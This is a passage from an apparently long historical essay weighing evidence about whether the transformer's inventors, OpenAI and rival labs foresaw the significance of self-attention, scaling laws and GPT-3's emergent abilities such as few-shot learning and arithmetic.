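The earliest evidence is a design document that Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Polosukhin wrote before Polosukhin left Google, when their model had not yet outperformed any other. They titled it "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks" and opened it with the sentence "We are awesome". The words "Various Tasks" are more useful evidence, because they show that the three were aiming for a general method from the start, though not that they expected to succeed.

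Vaswani and colleagues ended "Attention Is All You Need" with plans to extend the transformer to "input and output modalities other than text", and named images, audio and video. Uszkoreit recalled in 2024 that the team had understood this was potentially quite a big deal and had obsessed over that passage.

A plan like this is weak evidence by itself, because researchers routinely end papers with one. Suppose 95% of researchers who strongly believed in their method's generality would write such a sentence, and so would 80% of those who didn't. A reader who had thought it 30% likely that the team held that belief should then move to about 34%. The full sentence is also more modest than people now make it sound. The team mentioned images, audio and video as examples of large inputs. To handle these, they planned to investigate "local, restricted attention mechanisms", in which each position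 is compared only with its neighbours. They were stating an ambition for their design and also acknowledging a weakness in it, the four billion comparisons.

What the team did next is much better evidence. Four days after the paper appeared, most of the same authors published MultiModel, a single network for several kinds of data, so they must have been working on it while they wrote about their plans. On 31 August 2017 Uszkoreit wrote that they had "already started applying" the transformer to images and video. In 2025 he recalled that by that December they had models generating images, though not yet very well, and prototypes for genetic data and protein structure. People who mention future work only out of routine don't usually carry it out the same summer. The team's work therefore shows that they took the idea of a general architecture seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they thought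 they were to succeed.

Google's provisional patents are much weaker evidence. The company filed them quickly, but it did that for much of its research so that it had patents to defend itself with. Its decision to publish the work and release the code is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody in charge thought the design valuable enough to keep secret, or perhaps Google just published its AI research out of habit. Uszkoreit said on *What's Your Problem?* that publication came from a "deep conviction" at Google at the time.

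The opinions of the first outside readers also survive. Parmar remembered the conference's three reviews as one positive, one extremely positive and one "This is OK". They look warmer than that in NIPS's *Attention is All you Need* (2017), the conference's review page for the paper. One reviewer called the paper a clear accept and "already the talk of the community", had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system, and expected improvements like this to affect language research "almost instantly". The same reviewer thought none of the underlying techniques were strikingly new. Another praised an entirely novel architecture but wanted a test on long sentences, which was a fair request because much of the argument for the design was about the distance between words. The third wrote a few approving lines and hoped for a more detailed version.

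None of the three raised uses outside language. But an anonymous reviewer with the paper and the code foresaw the design's significance for language about as well as its inventors did. Any advantage the inventors had was in seeing that the design might work on other kinds of data.

The organisers put the paper in an evening poster session, the usual format for accepted papers, where authors answer questions beside a printed summary. Word had spread so far by the day of the session, 6 December 2017, that a crowd stayed for about four hours, until security had to send everyone out. Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, came by to praise the work. When the podcast's host compared the team to the Beatles, Uszkoreit objected that their work was still very specialised, and settled for "cool hipster band".

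### What the inventors remember

Uszkoreit has the best claim to having believed in self-attention early. He says he began thinking around 2014 about a network that relied on it, and two papers support the outline of his account. In 2016 he and colleagues published a system that used attention without recurrence and got good results on short pieces of text. A footnote in the 2017 paper credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks and starting the effort to test the idea. He had to argue for it, because his father, Hans Uszkoreit, a well-known computational linguist, doubted it, and his co-authors on the 2016 paper preferred to use what they had in Google's search and advertising.

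He foresaw that the method was feasible, but it is unclear how confident he was. He told *What's Your Problem?* that Polosukhin's coming departure was an important catalyst. Polosukhin had a few months left with Google's computers, nobody left to manage and nothing to lose, so he was willing to try something crazy, and his attitude spread. This suggests that the people involved saw the project as a gamble, and didn't necessarily think it was likely to succeed.

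Vaswani remembers suspecting that the transformer would be general. One night at the office, while the team was writing the paper, he told Gomez that the work would go beyond translation, because speech, sound and vision ultimately had to come together in one architecture. He similarly told Dawson (2023), for *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, an article from Vaswani's old university, that he had been looking for "a universal model". The MultiModel work is consistent with this account. But according to the Financial Times in 2023, he had also wondered whether a transformer could compose music, and was amazed when it generated classical piano music as well as the best systems of the day. He may have expected the design to be general without expecting each new use to work so well.

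Gomez made a bolder claim. At a 2024 panel of the paper's authors, which NVIDIA hosted and wrote up, he said that the ambition to handle every kind of data "was there on day zero". But he joined in 2017, after the others had named the project and written the design document, so the document's title is better evidence on this point than his memory. Jones said on the same panel that the team was surprised when they started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it got better. They evidently had not worked out in advance that the model could do without those parts.

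One recorded forecast of failure came from Mat Kelcey, a colleague who was not on the project. He had introduced Jones to self-attention, and when Jones later described the transformer to him, he remembers replying, "I'm not sure that's going to work". Kelcey now calls this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life. The story is easy to believe because it doesn't flatter him, but he is being hard on himself. It was reasonable to be unsure before the results came in, and someone who had put the chance of success at 40% could have said the same.

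Shazeer joined after overhearing colleagues discuss the idea in a corridor. He told the Financial Times that he had thought it would make life "much, much better for all AI researchers", a large claim about the field but not about the public. By Kaiser's account, he went further around the time of the paper, proposing to Google's executives that they abandon the search index, the catalogue of web pages behind the company's main product, and train a huge transformer instead.

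Even Kaiser, who had helped build the transformer, thought this was ridiculous. His recollection is good evidence about both men because it makes Shazeer look far-sighted at Kaiser's expense, though a dated memo would be better. If the account is right, Shazeer foresaw in 2017 that a single network might hold and retrieve much of what people search for. Kaiser's reaction doesn't necessarily mean he thought the transformer was unimportant. The largest one in the paper could translate sentences, and someone could think that very important without wanting to bet Google's income on it.

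Shazeer also did not foresee how famous the paper would become. The eight authors marked themselves as equal contributors and listed their names in random order, and Shazeer has since joked that he might have worried more about the order if he had known.

### Did anyone at Google realise what it meant?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that when the paper came out, "I don't think anyone at Google realized what it meant". Uszkoreit disagreed in 2024. He said it had been pretty evident to the team that transformers could do "really magical things", and that Google could realistically have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. He thought the better question was why the company had seen this and done nothing, and he called the answer tricky.

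Both men had something to gain. Altman ran a rival company whose most famous product was built on Google's invention, and his version makes OpenAI's success look like the result of better judgement. Uszkoreit's version gives his team credit for foresight and puts the blame on Google. Neither was well placed to know everything he asserted. Altman had not worked at Google, and Uszkoreit's dates for a GPT-3 that Google never built are a guess.

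Taken literally, Altman's claim is wrong. The work on images in the summer of 2017 shows that several people at Google realised the transformer was a general design, and Shazeer's proposal, if Kaiser remembers it correctly, went further than anything OpenAI is known to have planned for transformers that year. Kaiser already worked for OpenAI when he told that story, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Google. (Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI as well.)

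The claim holds up better for Google's leadership. Team members recalled that their bosses had shown little interest in updates on the project, and senior people at the company regarded it as one interesting piece of research among many. Google did start putting transformers into its products in 2018, so executives saw some value in them, but nobody made them the company's main focus. Uszkoreit's "we saw it" is true of him and some colleagues, but the people who controlled the budget may not have seen it. If they didn't, Google's failure to act is less puzzling than he suggests.

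### How quickly OpenAI took it up

In the usual account, Ilya Sutskever, who had advised the AlphaGo project while at Google Brain and was by then OpenAI's chief researcher, saw the transformer's potential at once. Soon after the paper appeared, he suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work with the transformer. This is a recollection with no exact date, but OpenAI's publications show that the timing can't be far off.

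OpenAI's *Requests for Research 2*, a list of open problems for newcomers that seems to date from January 2018, includes two that use transformers. The first is to train a transformer or a similar model on recordings of ten Atari games, continue the training on an eleventh, and measure how much the first ten helped and how large the model has to be for them to help. The second is to find a more efficient form of attention, starting from a transformer trained as a language model. So within about seven months of the transformer's publication, OpenAI's researchers were treating Google's translation system as a standard tool for modelling any sequence, including the moves in a video game.

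Later in 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced the first GPT model. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a language model on a large and varied collection of ordinary text, then trained it further on particular tasks, such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method is the same as in the Atari problem, with text in place of games. It was useful because ordinary text is abundant, while examples that people have labelled for a particular task are scarce.

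OpenAI was quick, but it is less clear whether its leaders knew what they had. The Boston Globe (2023) attributes to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, the view that Radford was "the initial breakthrough behind ChatGPT". Brockman said the company supported Radford because they liked him, and so let him "do whatever he wanted". That describes confidence in a person more than in a plan. The 2018 paper was about doing better on existing tests of language understanding, and it gives no more sign of a coming consumer product than the transformer paper did.

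### From a general design to a chatbot

To get from the transformer of 2017 to ChatGPT, developers had to train it on text of every kind, make it far larger, and teach it to respond usefully to people. Vaswani and colleagues had trained theirs to translate, using 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French. Someone could foresee that the same design would suit pictures or music without foreseeing the steps that led to ChatGPT.

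The team saw early on that the transformer could write. Soon after the paper, researchers at Google used a version of it to generate imaginary Wikipedia articles, including some about "The Transformer", and this helped convince the team that it was a general language model. But one of the goals in the 2017 paper was to make generation "less sequential", so that the model would not have to produce its output one word at a time. GPT-3 and ChatGPT still wrote that way. The goal was sensible because writing word by word is slow, but it suggests that the team was thinking about how to make a translator faster and did not yet see that the existing procedure already provided most of what a chatbot would need.

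Shazeer is the most likely exception. He remembers believing, before he joined the project, that computers could hold fluent conversations and that the language models of the time were nowhere near it. His later work is consistent with that. He and a colleague, Daniel de Freitas, built a chatbot called Meena at Google, and in 2021, after the company declined to release it, they left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. He clearly expected chatbots to matter by then, a year before ChatGPT, but the evidence for how much of this he expected in 2017 is his own memory.

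According to Dawson, ChatGPT was not necessarily Vaswani's goal. In July 2025, the host of *What's Your Problem?* asked Uszkoreit whether what had happened since the paper surprised him. "Of course", he said. He and his colleagues had seen by 2018 or 2019 that something really exciting was happening, but he was still surprised that ChatGPT had suddenly become the fastest-growing consumer product ever, because he thought it did not go far beyond language models they had seen a few years earlier. By his own account, he had not foreseen how much the public would care about the system, though its abilities did not surprise him.

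## Did OpenAI predict what GPT-3 could do?

OpenAI's researchers predicted quite accurately how good GPT-3 would be at its training task, guessing the next piece of a text. They had no comparable method for predicting what else it could do. They expected a larger model to be better at learning new tasks from examples, but probably didn't know how much better. They published no forecast of which skills would appear.

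The first GPT model, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters (the network's adjustable weights). GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes nearly the same design as GPT-2, with a larger model, more varied text and longer training. Anyone at OpenAI who expected a big improvement must therefore have expected most of it to come from scale.

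### Belief in scale before GPT-3

The idea that larger models with more data would improve predictably came from outside OpenAI. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu published the largest test of it up to then, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained leading neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of their data, roughly doubling the subset each time, and looked for the model size that worked best for each subset. The experiments would have taken one graphics chip about 50 years.

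In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, so ten times as much data multiplied the error by 10^−0.066, or about 0.86. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, and two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same β.

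This mattered for research budgets because a laboratory can buy data and compute, while new designs often depend on what Hestness and colleagues called "unreliable epiphany". They also pointed out that the curve must eventually flatten because some errors are unavoidable, and that with such a small exponent, language models would need far more data to improve much.

They cited earlier results, including Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that Dario Amodei and colleagues had built at Baidu. Its error rate had also fallen along a power law as the team trained it on more recordings. Amodei later oversaw research at OpenAI and co-authored the GPT-3 paper, so at least one insider had seen such a curve years before GPT-3.

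The first two GPT models added a reason to care about language in particular. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that GPT-1 had learned from a narrow range of literary text, and that getting better at predicting this text had not made it much better at predicting other kinds. He remembers this changing only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This is his recollection, but OpenAI did broaden the training data in this way, and broadened it again for GPT-3.

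### The formula of January 2020

By January 2020 OpenAI had its own scaling laws. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss on text not used in training.

The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. A loss of L means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−L.

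For models with plenty of data, trained until they stopped improving, the researchers found that

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c = 8.8 × 10^13

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary and the positions of words. For a model the size of GPT-2,

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 = 58,667^0.076 ≈ 2.30

and for one the size of GPT-3,

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / 1.75 × 10^11)^0.076 = 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60

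So making the model 117 times larger should cut the loss by 30%. The typical probability of the correct token would rise from 10% to 20%. The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

OpenAI could not afford to train GPT-3 until it stopped improving, so a second formula gives a fairer prediction. It relates the loss to compute:

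L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations. That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.76.

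The two predictions, 1.60 and 1.76, are consistent. The second is 10% higher, and Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a fairly large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above where it would end up.

Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against compute and found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure". That continued trend is a better test of the January formulas than whether GPT-3's loss was exactly 1.76, because the formulas' constants depend on the data and vocabulary, and GPT-3 was trained on a different data mixture.

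OpenAI published the formula in January, and GPT-3's results matched it four months later. Dated evidence of this kind is missing for AlphaGo and the transformer. OpenAI may already have been training GPT-3 in January, but the formula was fitted to models no larger than GPT-2, so the timing hardly matters. OpenAI did even better with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

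OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-3's loss, but its advice on how to use compute held up less well. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger, and wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training it on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind's study of its Chinchilla model found that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how the labs counted parameters, since OpenAI left out the vocabulary parameters and DeepMind included them. A smaller model trained on more text would probably have done better than GPT-3 with the same compute.

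### What the loss left out

A predicted loss of about 1.76 does not show whether a model will be able to add. Kaplan and colleagues, who included some of the people who made the forecast, recognised this limit in January 2020, before GPT-3 came out. They warned that smooth improvements in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared this to the economy, where steady overall growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

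GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard example. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, on the same amount of text. It gave each model a prompt with fifty worked sums followed by a new one, and counted only exact answers as correct. On three-digit addition, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%. The model with 13 billion scored 8%, and GPT-3, the largest, scored 80%.

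The table compares results on three other tests with the loss the first formula gives for each model size. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz, and in the last test the model has to restore a word with a stray symbol between each letter and the next.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Removing stray symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.33 | 32% | 4.5% | 4% |
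| 2.7 billion | 2.20 | 42% | 9% | 7% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.06 | 52% | 12% | 11% |
| 13 billion | 1.95 | 58% | 56% | 27% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 71% | 100% | 67% |

Someone who had seen only the first three rows could have guessed GPT-3's TriviaQA score fairly well, but would probably have guessed far too low on addition.

The models do not seem to have memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Some wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

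A model could learn to add without a noticeable change in its loss, because the loss averages over everything in the text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 80%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.2, but its average loss falls by only a millionth of that drop, or 0.0000044. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02, some 4,500 times as much, between runs that differ only in their random starting point.

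Eight of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper later moved to the AI company Anthropic and helped write *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper argued that the loss of large models is predictable but their abilities are not. It gave two examples besides GPT-3's ability to add numbers. Versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

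They also described a more ordinary reason for surprise. A language model accepts any text as input, so a skill can go unnoticed until someone tries it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right prompts could make it produce text about anything.

Anthropic had some reason to stress surprise, because it presents itself as a company concerned with the dangers of AI, and unpredictable models make a good argument for caution. But the addition scores come from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and anyone can check them. Ganguli and colleagues also acknowledged that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, because a developer can be confident of getting a better model overall without knowing what it will be good at. In terms of the rule for spending decisions given earlier, the formula made it almost certain that GPT-3 would work as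 a language model, but did not provide an estimate of how much that would be worth.

### Sudden abilities, or strict marking?

Researchers soon called abilities like GPT-3's addition "emergent." In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models don't, and concluded that one can't predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

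In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the test. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they claimed that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", and that other metrics show smooth and predictable improvement.

Addition shows how this could happen. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p³. If p rises from 20% to 43% to 93% as models grow, the exact-answer score goes from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. Those are roughly the scores of OpenAI's models under 6 billion parameters, its 13-billion model and GPT-3. A researcher counting digits would have seen fairly steady progress. A researcher counting exact answers would have seen almost nothing,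 and then a leap. (Real models work in tokens that can hold several digits, so the actual figures would be different.)

Another part of the apparent leap comes from the choice of model sizes. OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, while most of the other steps were about twofold. Any skill that improved within that gap would look sudden on a graph. But the gap can't explain the jump in two-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size.

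Strict marking doesn't explain every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and by the squared error of its probabilities across all the options. The last two measures are continuous, so if the objectors were right, they should have shown gradual improvement. But on all three, performance began to improve only once the model's loss fell below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

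Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, they don't show that OpenAI could have predicted GPT-3's arithmetic. A curve that looks smooth once all the points are plotted can still be hard to predict from the early ones. To forecast the 80% score, someone in early 2020 would have had to measure how often small models got individual digits right, assume that the trend would continue, and work out what it implied for whole answers. OpenAI had the models to try this, but neither the scaling-law paper nor the GPT-3 paper describes an attempt. People who use a calculator care about the exact answer, so they would want a forecast of the strict score.

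### Can developers forecast abilities now?

Researchers today usually predict a model's loss from compute, then predict its score on a particular task from the loss, using smaller models to fit both curves. The second step is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task scores closely fitted a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that small changes in the set-up could reverse the conclusion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) sums up the research as showing that extrapolation from compute to accuracy can be reliable when one team controls the data and the training, but often fails when the models come from different sources.

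It may be easier to predict the order in which skills appear. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks during the training of models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The tasks reached a set accuracy in much the same order in each model, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and combined tasks usually came after their components. The researchers could also use the models' internal representations to predict much of the learning curve for combined tasks they had not yet tested. With a result like this in 2020, OpenAI could have guessed that three-digit addition would follow two-digit addition, which its 13-billion-parameter model already got right about half the time, but it would not have known how large a model it needed.

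Chance also limits what anyone can forecast. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used small public models of five sizes, with ten models at each size that differed only in their random starting weights. Some skills appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when the model learned the attention pattern that the task needed. The paper builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues, also from 2026, that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, and that larger models succeed more often. If GPT-3's skills depended on chance in this way, the best possible forecast would have been a probability, such as a 70% chance of learning three-digit addition. OpenAI trained the full model only once, and its researchers decided that retraining would cost too much even after they found a bug in the filter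 meant to keep test questions out of the training data.

A developer may get some warning of a new ability while a model is training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that a simple attention pattern, looking back at the previous token, appeared before the ability to continue a repeated sequence in all seven sets of public models examined. Many researchers think this copying ability is a building block of few-shot learning. On four of five sets, the pattern also gave an earlier warning than the loss did, although the loss did better than the researchers had predicted. The method is promising, but it works for one known ability with a known precursor. It also works only after training has begun, so it could not have helped OpenAI decide in January 2020 whether GPT-3 was worth training.

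### Was few-shot learning expected?

GPT-3's best-known ability was few-shot learning. The first GPT model needed further training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could put a few English sentences and their French translations into the prompt, add another English sentence, and get its translation, with no change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues usually gave it 10 to 100 examples. They also tested it with one example, and with an instruction but no examples.

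The best evidence that OpenAI expected GPT-3's abilities comes from GPT-2. The title of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", shows that the company was already looking for tasks a model could do without special training. GPT-2 did poorly on them. It answered 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test made from real searches. On CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, it scored 55, while the best specialised systems scored above 90. GPT-3 scored 15% on Natural Questions and 82 on CoQA with no examples, and 30% and 85 with a few.

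In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues said they trained the model to test a hypothesis. Larger models had a lower loss, and learning from the prompt depends on skills stored in the parameters, so they thought it "plausible" that this kind of learning would also improve strongly with scale. They wrote this after seeing the results, and may have tidied up the hypothesis in hindsight. But the reasoning follows naturally from the GPT-2 paper and the January formulas, which both came earlier, and if they had wanted to claim they had known, they would probably have used a stronger word than "plausible".

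Amodei told Patel that around the time of GPT-2, he saw that a model given a list of house sizes and prices would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. "Not great, but it does it," he said. If he remembers the date correctly, he had seen a crude form of few-shot learning at least a year before the GPT-3 paper.

OpenAI gave the press a different account in an undated statement, also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It says that the company set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it, and that "out of this model emerged a new capability". The statement lists Amodei as vice-president of research, a job he left at the end of 2020, so it must date from that year. Read literally, the statement means that OpenAI was aiming for size and discovered few-shot learning by accident. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, or with OpenAI's earlier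 measurements of a weaker version of this ability in GPT-2.

Both accounts can be partly right, because someone who had predicted that few-shot learning would improve could still be surprised by how much it did. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford, called GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples "surprising behavior" that was mostly absent from GPT-2. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, was a co-chair of the AI Index, though he may not have chosen the word "surprising". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion organised by OpenAI and Stanford researchers in October 2020 also found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

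GPT-3's failures also suggest that its makers had no detailed forecast. With examples in the prompt, it beat the best earlier systems on TriviaQA and, by 18 percentage points, on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. People could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But it scored 49%, about chance level, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight GPT-3 models could spell a word backwards. Brown and colleagues called the weak results on comparison tasks "especially striking", given how well GPT-3 did elsewhere. They suggested, reasonably but only after the tests, that reading text in only one direction might have limited its performance.

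So the team seems to have expected few-shot learning to improve but to have been unsure how much. In the terms used for the other cases, they foresaw feasibility, because they had already seen few-shot learning work a little, but they foresaw capability only roughly.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei claims to have believed in scale well before GPT-3. He told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis he had in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its argument was that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much. "I think I listed seven of them," he said, and went through them from memory:

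- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, and how broad a range they cover
- how long the training lasts
- an objective that can keep driving improvement as the model grows, such as predicting text or winning a game
- two conditions, which he described together, for keeping the numbers inside the network stable so that training runs smoothly

It is unclear whether any copy from the time is public. Without one, we have only a recollection of the document, and the details may have changed. For example, his explanation of the fifth item mentions rewards from human feedback and from mathematics and coding problems, which sounds more like AI training in 2026.

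The date is also uncertain. Amodei said he wrote the document in 2017, but he also said that the first GPT model "had just come out" at the time, and OpenAI released that model in June 2018. He also placed the document a couple of years before "The Bitter Lesson", an essay with a similar message that the computer scientist Rich Sutton published in March 2019, which fits 2017 better. Amodei may have written it in late 2017, when by his account Alec Radford was already working on the first GPT, and used "come out" to refer to early results inside OpenAI. Or he may have misremembered the date by a year. People tend to remember becoming confident earlier than they did, as in the experiment that Roese and Vohs describe.

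The one-year difference matters somewhat, because by mid-2018 Amodei could have read Baidu's scaling study and seen the first GPT's results, which would have made it easier to believe in scale. On either date, the document would come before GPT-2 and OpenAI's own scaling laws. The account is also plausible because Deep Speech 2 had already given him a reason to believe in scale.

Even if he wrote exactly what he remembers, he did not predict GPT-3. He said the document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", since at the time OpenAI was also working on robots and the video game Dota. A list of what matters for training is not a forecast of what a model of a given size will be able to do, or when anyone will build it. The document is better evidence of a research strategy, which OpenAI did follow.

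In the same interview Amodei recalled being much less certain than the title suggests. When he first saw the scaling of language models in 2019, he said, it was "a 50/50 thing", and he thought it much more likely than other people did. From the context, "it" was probably AI becoming extremely capable, though this isn't entirely clear. That is a far bigger claim than anything about GPT-3. His memory of being unsure is somewhat easier to believe than a claim of certainty, although it also makes him look more foresighted than other people.

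### "Way too much"

In 2020, OpenAI sounded less confident in public than its later history suggests. In the press statement, it said "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling" and that GPT-3 would need to be combined with new ideas. The GPT-3 paper also said that simply scaling up text prediction was likely to run into limits, and mentioned learning from human preferences as one possible addition.

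The January formulas provided some grounds for this pessimism. They could not hold indefinitely, because they implied that as compute grew, the loss would eventually fall below what the slowly growing supply of training data allowed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two predictions would conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, at a loss of about 1.7, though they thought the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. In January they called this point many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 then used about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of the estimate. The press statement doesn't explain its pessimism, and this may not have been the reason, but a researcher who took the estimate seriously could well have thought that the scaling trend would soon end. The estimate was a poor forecast, since GPT-4's loss continued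 to follow a scaling law.

Sam Altman's best-known comment was a tweet on 19 July 2020, when people with early access were posting GPT-3's output online. He wrote that the hype was "way too much". He called the model impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He described it as only an early glimpse of an AI that would change the world.

Altman wrote the tweet after GPT-3 was finished, so it can't show what he had expected the model to do. His description was accurate, since the paper had documented the same weaknesses two months earlier, so the tweet is not a sign that he misunderstood the model, as people sometimes claim. He also had a reason to lower expectations, because OpenAI was starting to sell access to GPT-3 and customers who had seen only the best examples would be disappointed. The tweet doesn't show what he privately expected of the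 next models either. He could have thought people were too excited about GPT-3 and not nearly excited enough about what would follow, and his remark about an early glimpse gives that reading some support.

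## Why did Google, DeepMind and Microsoft judge language models differently from OpenAI?

Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Microsoft could read the same papers as OpenAI's researchers, and their employers had far more money. Yet only some of them came to share OpenAI's view of language models at about the same time, whereas most should have if working at a leading lab gave people foresight. Two engineers at Google were pressing for a public chatbot about two years before ChatGPT, while the head of DeepMind expected language models to disappoint.

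Google and Microsoft could have afforded to build GPT-3, so its cost doesn't explain the difference. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay written soon after the model appeared, estimated that it took about $5 million of compute and perhaps $10 million of labour. Google and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals had the hardware, budgets and people, but did not believe in scale the way Sutskever, Amodei and others at OpenAI did. The rivals may instead have believed in it but had more to lose from releasing a chatbot, or they may have been trying to build something else.

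### What changed Kevin Scott's mind

The best dated evidence is an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. It was released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, with most of its text redacted. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He called that a mistake, because the labs had used the infrastructure they built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

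BERT, the model that worried Scott, is a transformer that Google introduced in October 2018. It is trained to fill in words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. This makes it good at working out what a search query means, but it isn't designed to write. Its larger version has 340 million parameters. Even with the published design, Microsoft needed about six months to train a copy because its computing systems were inadequate. Scott reckoned that by then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to bigger models. Four months before he wrote, OpenAI, a far smaller organisation, had announced GPT-2, which was more than four times the size of the larger BERT.

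Scott also had evidence from Google's products. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and he thought Gmail's sentence completions were getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

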